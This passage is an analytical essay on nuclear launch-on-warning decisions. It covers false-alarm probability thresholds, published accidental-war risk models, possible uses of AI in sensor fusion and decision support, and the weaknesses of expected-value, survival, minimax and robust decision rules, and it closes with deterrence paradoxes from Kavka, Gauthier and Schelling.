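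A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack gains less by launching its land-based missiles early. If this reduces G from 5 to 0.5 while L stays at 100, the threshold rises from 95.2 to 99.5 per cent. If G falls to 0.05, the threshold is 99.95 per cent, and if G is zero, launching on warning is never better than waiting. G is negative if launching early would make a real war worse, for example by destroying a chance to stop it after a limited attack. In that case, waiting is better even if missiles are certain to be coming.

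Critics of launch under attack in effect argue that G is already close to zero. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) finds "no appreciable benefits to national security" in keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. That conclusion is persuasive if American submarines can receive orders after an attack. Hart and Goldwater warned that an enemy's submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of America's command posts and ground-based sensors soon after being detected. If nobody survived to send an order, or the order could not get through, the missiles on American submarines would reduce G very little. Protecting communications therefore raises the launch threshold, as protecting weapons does.

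The same formula can support a smaller response to a weak warning. Suppose that starting the bombers' engines would gain 5 if the attack were real, by saving the aircraft, and lose 0.05 if it were not. The threshold is then about 1 per cent, so a single alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real is enough to justify starting them. Hart and Goldwater defended the bomber crews' response in 1980 on similar grounds. Starting the engines still carries some loss because the other side may see the preparations and raise its own alert level.

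### Published models of mistaken war

The threshold applies to one alarm, but a government also has to choose a standing policy for alarms. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies for American forces: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond, either because its warning and command system had failed or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces.

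Paté-Cornell and Neu's model covers the sensors, communication links and computers, and the steps that authorise a launch. It compares the two kinds of failure, so a government can see how much protection against one it would give up to reduce the other. But they describe their analysis of whether second-strike forces would survive as "very crude". This limitation matters because the survival of those forces largely determines how much a country gains by launching early.

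*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch in response to a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one. If any of several events could cause the next failure, the model adds their rates. If several conditions have to occur together, it multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probability of each condition. The model assumes that false alarms arrive at random but at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).

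Barrett and colleagues took their false-alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, compiled in earlier studies including Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985). They put the most likely chance of a crisis at 2 per cent a year, based on one Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years. They had no data on how often leaders would launch when a serious false alarm reached them in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. For calmer periods they had one case, in 1995, when Russian leaders did not attack in response to a Norwegian research rocket.

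The model gave a mean probability of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent. Its 90 per cent range ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold difference. The historical record does little to narrow this range. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for the 37 years the model covers would be 47 per cent. At 7 per cent, it would be about 7 per cent, which makes the top of the range doubtful but does not rule it out. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular results.

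The model is more useful for finding out what reduces the risk. In the model, moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cut the median from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, because leaders would have more time to discover that an alarm was false. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives the input values needed to calculate the effect of the extra time. If officers take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, and resolution times follow the exponential distribution the model assumes, the chance that an alarm remains unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w ÷ 3.5). That chance is 40 per cent after 3.25 minutes, the model's most likely decision time for an apparent submarine attack on the United States in a crisis, and 0.3 per cent after 20.25 minutes, the figure for an intercontinental attack.

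Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods the two countries require alarms from both satellites and radars before considering a launch, but that in a crisis they accept an alarm from one kind of sensor to save time. Borning thought that a country that activated launch on warning only in a crisis would in effect be admitting that it distrusted the system, then relying on it when caution mattered most.

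The supplement also quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, on an American rule that could make this worse. Blair says NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two gave positive indications. International tension, counted as strategic intelligence, could therefore confirm a single false alarm. With the invented sensor, one alarm would reach the 95.2 per cent threshold only if the prior chance of an attack in that hour were already about 1 in 50, and a tense week does not by itself justify a prior that high.

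According to Blair, NORAD would also have counted an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. But radars can fail together for natural reasons. CBS News reports that a burst of radio waves from the sun degraded the early-warning radars in 1967, and that NORAD had solar forecasters on duty who could explain it. Without such an explanation, a similar storm during a crisis could have looked like sabotage.

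### Could AI reduce false alarms?

AI might help at several points in this process. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. Saltini and colleagues expect that software combining data from different sensors will reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

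AI could make alarms much more reliable. If it cut the invented satellite's false alarms from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of quiet hours without missing more attacks, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. With two sensors, the improvement would depend on which false alarms AI removed. If it eliminated every fault that affected only one sensor but left the 500 shared ones, a double alarm would still have only a 16 per cent chance of being real. If it also cut the shared faults to 50, that chance would rise to 66 per cent.

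AI could also create a new shared cause of error, since mistakes by one program that filters both the satellite and the radar data can affect both. Combining the data may also hide useful disagreements. In June 1980, officers noticed the chip failure partly because their screens showed different numbers, and software that merged those numbers into one estimate would have removed that clue. A safer design would keep the original sensor feeds visible and use AI to point out where they conflict.

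The claim that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks is the hardest part of the case to support. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can measure that rate directly. Engineers can estimate the rate from test launches and simulations, but a real attacker might jam radars, use decoys or fire a missile that no one has seen in flight. Messmer warns that AI trained on data from other crises may misread signals in a nuclear one. The National Security Archive describes a simulated missile attack conference that President Carter joined in 1977. Such drills can test whether people know the procedure, but they do not provide data on how a real attack would look.

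False alarms are easier to measure, but only for one sensor at a time. If a sensor gave no false alarms in 3,000 quiet hours, or about four months, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 1,000 hours. To show in the same way that two sensors give a false alarm together less than once in a million hours, they would need 3 million quiet hours, or about 340 years. No trial before approval could last that long, so engineers would have to judge whether the sensors are independent by inspecting the design and deliberately introducing faults to see whether both fail together. In the invented case, assuming independence raises the probability of an attack from 16 to 99 per cent.

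## Where expected-value and survival models fail

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that, in the main theory of rational choice under uncertainty, people should choose the option with the highest expected value. A survival-based model ranks options by the chance that a named thing, such as the state, survives, either as the only criterion or as the first. Both can lead to recommendations that almost nobody would accept on reflection, but the alternatives also have faults.

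### What expected value does well

Suppose an enemy has moved its missiles out of their bases. A leader can wait and negotiate, put forces on alert and send people to shelters, or strike the missiles first with nuclear weapons. The table gives invented losses in points. One point equals a million deaths on any side, and officials have converted other harms, such as the disruption caused by an alert, to points at rates they approved in advance.

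| Option | Enemy is bluffing | Enemy plans a limited attack | Enemy plans an all-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| Alert | 5 | 5 | 220 |
| Strike first | 100 | 100 | 150 |

If analysts put the chances of the three cases at 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 300 = 3.9 points. It is 7.15 for the alert and 100.5 for the first strike, so waiting ranks first.

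An officer who disagrees can point to the number he thinks is wrong, and analysts can test how much it matters. If the chance of a limited attack stays at 9 per cent, the alert ranks above waiting once the chance of an all-out attack exceeds 4.8 per cent. The first strike ranks above the alert only when that chance exceeds 57.6 per cent. Two advisers who put the chance of an all-out attack at 1 and 3 per cent therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, because waiting ranks first either way.

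Expected value also keeps choices consistent. A leader who prefers waiting to an alert, and an alert to a first strike, should prefer waiting to a first strike. If the leader instead preferred a first strike to waiting, the final choice could depend on the order in which staff presented the options. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of such conditions acts as if they had assigned a probability to each event and maximised expected utility.

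### Probabilities without a record

The 1 per cent in the example is not based on past cases, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Weather forecasters can check their models against the weather, but the National Academies found almost no data for calibrating models of nuclear risk.

Forecasters who study the same crisis can disagree widely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI and what might delay it, collects forecasts from the war in Ukraine. In October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within 12 months at 16 per cent. Six weeks later another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5 per cent. News between the two forecasts may explain some of the gap. Russia did not detonate a weapon, but both groups thought a detonation unlikely, so the outcome hardly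 shows which forecast was better. In the example, a threefold disagreement between 2 and 6 per cent would change which option ranks first.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg distinguished risk, where people have definite probabilities, from ambiguity, where they have little confidence in any estimate. He asked people to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many would rather bet on red than on black. But when they choose between betting on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", the same people often choose "black or yellow". The first choice makes sense if fewer than 30 balls are black, and the second if more than 30 are, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

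These people prefer the bets with known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, but he reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after he pointed out the conflict. Ellsberg's examples of ambiguity included the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. By contrast, a radar's rate of ordinary false alarms is closer to a risk, because engineers can count those alarms.

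Defenders of expected value reply that a probability can express a degree of belief as well as a frequency, and that analysts can revise it as evidence arrives, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes. As with disputed weights, analysts can use a range of probabilities to choose an option if the same one ranks first throughout the range, but in some ranges the ranking will change.

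For those cases Ellsberg proposed scoring each option by a mixture of two expected values:

score = c × best estimate + (1 − c) × worst reasonable estimate

The weight c, between 0 and 1, reflects confidence in the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate for an all-out attack is 1 per cent, but anything up to 15 per cent seems reasonable. Waiting then has an expected loss of 3.9 points at 1 per cent and 45.9 at 15 per cent, compared with 7.15 and 37.25 for the alert. With c at 0.5, the alert ranks first because its weighted loss is 22.2, compared with 24.9 for waiting. Waiting ranks first only if c is above about 0.73.

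Savage's supporters would object that this counts the worst cases twice, since the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg replied that the rule favours options whose expected results depend less on which estimate is right. That is a sensible aim when the stakes are high, but he acknowledged that the rule also favours familiar practices, whose risks people may wrongly think they understand. For example, a government that has kept missiles ready to launch for decades may think it knows the risks of doing so and see any change as a gamble, although luck may explain why nothing has gone wrong.

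### When a tiny probability decides everything

Expected value has a different problem when one outcome is vastly worse than the others. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade raises the expected value, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything.

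Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, ranking any certain good below a tiny chance of something enormous. It may be timid, sometimes ruling out an enormous gain because of a tiny increase in risk. Or it may be non-transitive, meaning it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. A similar proof applies to losses, which matter more in a nuclear crisis.

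In an invented example, option P leads to an expected 10 million deaths. Option Q leads to 1 million but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction, which the tool counts as the loss of 10 trillion future lives. That adds 100 million to Q's expected loss, so the tool ranks P first. If the chance of extinction is instead 1 in 10 million, it adds only 1 million, and the tool ranks Q first. The ranking therefore depends on a difference between two probabilities that no crisis staff could tell apart.

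Such small numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the model that produced them may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out reactions in lithium-7 that supplied much of the explosion's energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

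The chance that a model is wrong can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose a model puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has missed something important, in which case the true chance is 1 in 100. The overall probability of extinction is then about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the guess about the model's errors.

A designer can limit the influence of extreme outcomes with a bounded utility function, in which badness approaches a ceiling. In this invented version, the ceiling is 1:

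loss = 1 − e^(−deaths ÷ 500 million)

With this formula, an increase from 2 to 3 billion deaths adds only as much loss as the first 8 million deaths. Worse, the tool ranks a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 2 per cent chance of killing nobody as better than a certain 2 billion deaths. The gamble has an expected loss of 0.980, compared with 0.982 for the certain deaths, because the formula adds little loss for deaths beyond the first 2 billion.

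Changing the scale from 500 million to 8 billion reverses the ranking, giving a loss of 0.22 for the certain deaths and 0.62 for the gamble. No evidence about missiles or climate shows which scale is right, so critics call such bounds arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many have come before it. They also note that a bound can make distant events affect a choice. Under the formula above, if a pandemic elsewhere had already killed 2 billion people, every further death in the war would count for less.

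The best reply is that every value in the tool is a judgement, and officials can test a proposed scale on choices like this one. They can reject a value of 500 million because of the gamble the tool recommends when using it. But several scales will usually pass such tests, so the tool should show whether they produce different rankings.

If a tool ignores very small probabilities, its results can depend on how analysts divide up the possibilities. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. It would count a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war, but if an analyst split that chance into 20 scenarios of 1 in 20,000 each, it would ignore the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that gives almost no weight to the extreme ends of the full range of outcomes. This avoids the splitting problem, but a nuclear tool that used it could still neglect the disaster that people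 most wanted it to help prevent.

In many crises, the chance of nuclear war is large enough to matter even without these extreme values. It is safer to report the chance of extinction separately than to let it have a hidden, decisive effect on the ranking.

### When survival comes first

A good argument for giving survival special treatment is that a state must survive to pursue most of its other aims, such as protecting its citizens and keeping its promises to allies. Under a survival rule, officials also do not have to assign a value to the state's existence.

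A problem arises when a tool ranks options strictly by the state's chance of survival and uses deaths only to break ties. Suppose one option gives the state a 90.1 per cent chance of survival and kills 50 million foreigners, while another gives it a 90.0 per cent chance and kills none. The tool will choose the first. Ordinary weights would justify that choice only if the state's survival were worth more than 50 billion foreign lives (50 million ÷ 0.001), over six times the number of people alive.

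The extra 0.1 percentage points may not be real. If each estimate could be wrong by 5 points, the difference is far too small to show which option is safer.

Treating close estimates as ties seems an obvious fix. For example, the tool could ignore differences of up to one point and then choose the option with fewer foreign deaths.

| Option | Chance of state survival | Foreign deaths |
|---|---|---|
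| A | 90.0 per cent | None |
| B | 90.8 per cent | 10 million |
| C | 91.6 per cent | 20 million |

A now beats B, and B beats C, because each pair counts as a tie on survival and the first option kills fewer people. But C beats A because its chance of survival is 1.6 points higher. The repair has made the rankings circular, so the recommendation depends on which pair the tool compares first.

The tool can avoid this circularity by choosing the option with the fewest deaths among those that meet a minimum chance of survival. With a minimum of 85 per cent, it would choose option A. But it would reject an option with an 84.9 per cent chance of survival and no deaths in favour of one with an 85.1 per cent chance and 50 million deaths. The rule still has a sharp cut-off, in a different place, and officials would need another rule for a crisis in which no option reached 85 per cent.

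A pass-or-fail measure also leaves out the condition in which the state survives. Suppose a state passes if its government still controls most of its territory a year after the war. It would pass with 3 million dead and the power back on within a month, or with 90 million dead, no harvest and martial law. A tool using this measure would rank a 91 per cent chance of the second outcome above a 90 per cent chance of the first.

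First-strike stability analysis has a similar gap. The National Academies note that it covers only how each side's forces affect the incentive to strike first, so a leader cannot use it to judge what kind of country would remain after a nuclear war.

Designers can replace pass or fail with several grades, such as intact, damaged and ruined. They then have to weigh a higher chance of a damaged state against a lower chance of an intact one, which brings back the weights that the survival rule was meant to avoid.

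### One crisis and forty years

A risk that looks acceptable in one crisis may be unacceptable as a policy. If the chance of a mistaken nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such war in 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war from all causes at 1 per cent, to within an order of magnitude. According to the National Academies, he began with a limit that was clearly too high, 1 per cent a day, and one he considered clearly too low, one in a million a year. At the higher rate, people would not expect to live out the year. He then moved each limit inwards by a factor of ten until he could no longer easily rule out the remaining values. The National Academies thought the method deserved more study but noted that few people had tested it.

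A tenfold error in the estimated yearly risk, in either direction, makes a large difference over decades. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent amounts to 4 per cent over 40 years, and one of 10 per cent amounts to 99 per cent. Analysts also need to calculate the long-term risk for each estimate before averaging. If yearly risks of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent are equally likely, the average risk over 40 years is about 45 per cent. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 3.7 per cent, which would wrongly suggest a 40-year risk of 78 per cent.

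Nuclear crises weaken one common defence of expected value, that good and bad results average out over many decisions. An insurer can recover from a bad year, but a country may not get to make another decision after a nuclear war. Savage's argument for expected value does not depend on repetition, so expected value can still apply to a single choice. The better response to the lack of repetition is to calculate the expected value of a standing rule as well as of each decision made under it.

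Suppose a launch rule carries a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaken war in each serious crisis. Over 20 independent crises, the risk reaches about 10 per cent, but a leader in any one of them sees only the 0.5 per cent. A government that sets a launch threshold for a single alarm should therefore also estimate the risk over the whole period it expects to use the threshold. That estimate is uncertain too, because an enemy may learn the rule and officials may correct faults after a near miss.

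### Other rules for the same choice

Several decision rules do without precise probabilities. In the crisis with the missiles, they point to different options.

A worst-case rule chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst losses are 300 points for waiting, 220 for the alert and 150 for striking first, so the rule, though often called cautious, selects the first strike and starts a nuclear war. It does so even if the enemy is almost certainly bluffing, because it ignores probabilities. Ellsberg objected to using this kind of rule alone because it discards evidence that people have.

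An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the enemy plans an all-out attack, striking first would have been best, so the regret from waiting is 300 − 150 = 150.

| Option | Regret if bluffing | Regret if limited attack | Regret if all-out attack | Largest regret |
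|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 150 | 150 |
| Alert | 5 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Strike first | 100 | 95 | 0 | 100 |

The alert seems a reasonable compromise because it has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose planners then add a larger first strike that leads to a loss of 115 points in every case. The smallest possible loss in an all-out attack falls from 150 to 115, so the alert's maximum regret rises to 105. The original first strike's maximum regret is still 100, and the new option's is 115. Under the rule, the original first strike is now the preferred option, even though nothing about the enemy, the alert or that strike has changed. Anyone who controls the list of options could change the advice by adding one that nobody intends to use.

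Robust decision-making tests options across many models of the future to find one that does reasonably well in most of them and to identify the conditions in which that option fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's purpose as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Much of the work on the method concerns problems such as climate change and water supply, where planners can revise their choices over years.

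The next table gives the expected losses for five probabilities of an all-out attack, with the probability of a limited attack still at 9 per cent. One column assumes that an alert frightens the enemy and doubles the probability of an all-out attack.

| Chance of an all-out attack | Wait | Alert | Alert that doubles the chance | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 100.1 |
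| 1 per cent | 3.9 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 100.5 |
| 5 per cent | 15.9 | 15.8 | 26.5 | 102.5 |
| 10 per cent | 30.9 | 26.5 | 48.0 | 105.0 |
| 20 per cent | 60.9 | 48.0 | 91.0 | 110.0 |

Suppose officials want an option that is never more than 5 points worse than the best. In the five models where an alert does not provoke the enemy, the alert always meets that standard, while waiting meets it in four. If we add the five models where the alert does provoke the enemy, the alert meets the standard in six of the ten models and waiting meets it in nine. Striking first never meets the standard.

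The reversal shows that whoever chooses the models can influence the result, much as someone who sets probabilities can, because counting successes across models gives each model equal weight. But the exercise also identifies the assumption that matters most, which is how the enemy would react to an alert. Planners could look for an option that depends less on that assumption, such as opening the shelters first, watching the enemy's forces and alerting their own only if the enemy prepares to fire. Finding such an option takes several rounds of discussion, so the method suits peacetime planning and slow crises far better than a ten-minute decision.

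A fixed prohibition, like a legal constraint, rules out an option whatever its score. If a government forbids nuclear first use, the tool cannot recommend striking first because of an exaggerated warning, a new option on the list or an excessively cautious rule. With striking first excluded, the worst-case rule would choose the alert. The drawback is that the prohibition would still apply if an all-out attack were 90 per cent likely, when striking first would have the lowest expected loss in the table. Supporters can answer that a tool reporting 90 per cent is more likely to be wrong than to have found a true exception.

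Prohibitions also need careful wording. A ban on starting a nuclear war is clear enough to apply, but a ban on any option that might lead to one would rule out waiting, the alert and the first strike, since all three carry some risk. Officials also need another rule to rank the options that a prohibition still allows.

### The same problems without a machine

Many of these objections apply equally to leaders who never use a model. A general who relies on instinct has no more nuclear wars to learn from than a computer does. A president who puts the survival of the state above everything else can make the same bad trade for a tenth of a percentage point without seeing the number. People may be worse than models at accounting for repeated risks, since each leader faces only a few crises and may never add up the risks taken by others.

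The National Academies found that most American decision-makers guide strategy by leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence. This is quick enough for a crisis, but it is prone to bias and groupthink, and a small group of experts may consider only a narrow range of outcomes. Removing the model would not correct these weaknesses.

A fixed program will go on ranking the options it has even when the crisis no longer fits the table, a mismatch that a person can notice and respond to by asking for another option. The National Academies warn that small changes in the input to a deep-learning system, a program with many layers of learned calculations, can produce large changes in its output. They doubt that AI suits decisions in a nuclear crisis, because so little data exists, but they see a possible role for it in challenging human analysis during war games. In the missile crisis, such a tool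 could have shown an adviser who favoured striking first that the option had the lowest expected loss only if the chance of an all-out attack was above 57.6 per cent, and prompted the adviser to give evidence for a figure that high.

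## Advice after an attack and the threat made before it

A state threatens retaliation to deter attacks. If an enemy destroys its cities anyway, retaliating will not save the people who have died, and it may kill some of the survivors by provoking more strikes or worsening a famine. A decision-support system that ranks options by how many of the state's own people survive will then recommend against retaliating. An enemy who expects the state to follow that advice has reason to doubt the threat, which makes an attack more likely. The aim of keeping the state's people alive can therefore be a reason to make the threat before an attack and to abandon it afterwards.

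The conflict between the earlier threat and the later advice is greatest after an all-out attack. After a limited one, retaliation might still save lives, for example by destroying missiles the enemy has not yet fired or by discouraging another attack.

### Reasoning back from the last move

In this invented example, an enemy chooses whether to attack, and the defender then chooses whether to retaliate. Each side loses one point for every million of its own people killed, and the enemy values a successful attack at 10 points.

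| Course of events | Defender | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | −60 | +10 |
| Attack with retaliation | −65 | −80 |

Game theorists solve such a problem backwards, starting with the last choice. After an attack, the defender loses 65 points by retaliating and 60 by holding fire, so it holds fire. The enemy foresees this and attacks, because it gains 10 points by attacking and nothing by refraining. If the defender had no choice but to retaliate, the enemy would expect to lose 80 points and would not attack. The defender therefore loses 60 points because it is free to take the better option after an attack.

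The threat of retaliation can deter an enemy that isn't sure it will be carried out. If the enemy puts the chance at q, attacking is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 80 × q, which is negative once q exceeds 10 ÷ 90, or about 11 per cent. A human leader might well retaliate out of anger or grief, so an enemy could easily put the chance higher than that. A state that always obeyed a program built to maximise survivors would be more predictable. An enemy that stole a copy could run the program on the attack it was planning and see whether the state would respond.

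### Kavka's paradoxes

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka asks whether such a threat could be moral. He imagines a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the threatened harm is at most roughly equal to the harm it would prevent. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

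Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but the intention to retaliate also affects the enemy. If it deters an attack, the nation never has to act on it.

His second paradox is that a rational and morally good person cannot form this intention. Such a person knows there would be conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a silent pledge to retaliate would not change those reasons. The third paradox, which follows from the other two, is that it could be right for good people to corrupt themselves, for example by trying to become people who prefer revenge to protecting the innocent. A nation that already has the intention might even be wrong to reform.

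One reply is that the nation should bluff. Kavka accepts that bluffing is generally promising, so few real situations meet all his conditions. He answers that a nation could try to acquire the intention while bluffing, and keep bluffing if that failed. Another reply is that intending to do wrong is wrong whatever it prevents. Kavka's argument does not persuade someone who holds that view, because he assumes that preventing an enormous and unjust disaster can outweigh other moral considerations.

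A programmer could produce Kavka's "corruption" by changing one number, the value a tool gives to enemy losses. In the example, retaliation leaves the enemy 90 points worse off and the defender 5 points worse off. A tool that treated each point of enemy loss as a gain of more than 0.056 points would recommend retaliation. Kent and Thaler's formula also makes retaliation score better, because it penalises leaving the enemy undamaged. The threat would become more believable, but the tool would also rate a first strike more highly, since it would count enemy deaths as gains in every decision.

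### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the threat

David Gauthier, another philosopher, argued in 1984 that a rational person could both make the threat and carry it out. According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier starts from cases where intending an act has the highest expected value but performing it does not. Gauthier holds that forming the intention is rational in such cases, so acting on it is rational too.

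Suppose an attack would lose the defender 60 points and retaliating would lose it another 5. Suppose also that a real intention to retaliate cuts the chance of attack in a crisis from 4 to 1 per cent. Without that intention, the defender's expected loss is 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 points. With it, the expected loss is 0.01 × 65 = 0.65 points. On Gauthier's view, a leader who adopted a policy of retaliation because it lowers the expected loss should keep to it after an attack, even though retaliating then adds 5 points to the loss.

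The obvious objection is that the policy can no longer prevent an attack that has already happened, and retaliation can only add to the defender's losses. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, sides with Kavka against Gauthier, though he admires most of Gauthier's paper. He adds that if enough is at stake, pursuing it irrationally would also be morally wrong, so the paradoxes about rationality and morality become a single paradox.

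Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* gives two reasons for thinking that rational people could not intend to retaliate. They might care about survival above all, or a rational person might be unable to aim at senseless revenge. The first reason applies directly to a survival-based model.

Gauthier later changed his position, acknowledging in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) that his argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier papers, including the one from 1984. His later theory still defends keeping a promise to cooperate, because doing so can leave people better off than if they had never made the promise. It no longer defends carrying out a threat that has failed, because that leaves them worse off than if they had never made the threat.

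The critics are more convincing about what to do after an attack, but Gauthier's calculation is a sensible way to compare policies beforehand. The tool's specification therefore has to state whether it scores a standing policy or the next act, because the two can produce opposite advice from the same values. Scoring the policy does not by itself make the threat believable, because the enemy also has to expect that nobody will run the calculation again after the attack.

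### When each side fears the other

The enemy in these examples responds to what it thinks the defender will do. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) explains that each player's best action in a game of strategy depends on what the others do. A fixed probability may be adequate for sensor failure, but not for the actions of an adversary who is watching the other side's forces.

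*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how small initial probabilities of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears the other's fear of attack. The initial fear could come from a mistake. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) mentions Soviet hints that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on radar.

In an invented model of this effect, each side has a 5 per cent chance of striking for reasons of its own. Fear raises that chance by a fraction k of the other side's probability of striking. If both sides have the same probability p of striking, then p = 0.05 + k × p.

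| Stage of reasoning | k = 0.6 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before either side considers the other's fear | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| After one round | 8 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| After two rounds | 9.8 per cent | 13.6 per cent |
| Where the estimates settle | 12.5 per cent | 50 per cent |

A tool that entered 5 per cent and never updated it would be wrong by a factor of ten in the more fearful case. The tool's advice could also make the number out of date. If it recommended dispersing the bombers, the other side might see them leave and raise its own estimate.

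In another example with invented numbers, each country has an adviser that chooses between waiting and striking. If both wait, neither loses any points. If only one strikes, it loses 40 points and the other loses 70. If both strike, each loses 60.

An adviser that predicts the other side will wait recommends waiting, because striking would lose 40 points, but one that predicts a strike with certainty recommends striking first, because losing 60 points is better than losing 70. If the advisers on both sides predict a strike by the other side, both will recommend striking, and if their governments obey, both forecasts will come true. Comparing the forecasts with events would not show that the advice had caused the war.

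If the adviser is unsure, waiting has an expected loss of 70p and striking one of 60p + 40 × (1 − p), so striking is better only when p exceeds 80 per cent. A reviewer can test a tool by running it against a copy of itself from different starting expectations. If low expectations lead to peace and high ones to war, the leader needs to see both results.

Changing both sides' nuclear forces might remove the second result, but better forecasting would not. Schelling observed that if a country is too capable of a surprise attack, its enemy may strike first to avoid being disarmed. Suppose both sides move their weapons to submarines, which reduces a side's loss from being struck while waiting from 70 points to 58. Waiting is then better even if the other side is certain to strike, because striking as well would lose it 60 points.

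### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also explained how a state could pressure an enemy by raising the risk of war when a threat to start a war deliberately would be hard to believe. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) repeats his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber could hardly persuade the other by threatening to jump, since both would die. But moving closer to the edge creates a real chance that they will fall by accident, and the other climber may give in to end the danger.

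For example, suppose an enemy occupies territory worth 4 points to it and would lose 80 points in a war. It should withdraw if staying carries a risk of war above about 5 per cent. If the defender values the territory at 7 points and would lose 65 in a war, it can accept a risk of up to about 10 per cent. The defender could therefore try to force the enemy out by creating a risk of 6 per cent, perhaps by putting its forces on high alert.

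An adviser that counts only survival gives the territory no value, so it would recommend conceding rather than running that risk. The threat may still be unwise, because a state that ran a 6 per cent risk in ten separate crises would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one war. The state might also have misjudged how much the enemy values the territory, in which case the enemy would stay and both would go on running the risk.

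### Ways of binding the later choice

A state can make its threat more credible by arranging in advance how it will respond to an attack. The methods for doing this differ in who or what makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides on retaliation | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving forces with orders left in advance | The leader, before the attack | The orders may not fit the attack |
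| Delegation | Military commanders | A commander may fire without good reason |
| Semi-automatic system | An officer, once the system releases authority | The system may release authority by mistake |
| Fully automatic system | Nobody after the leader switches it on | A false alarm may start a war |

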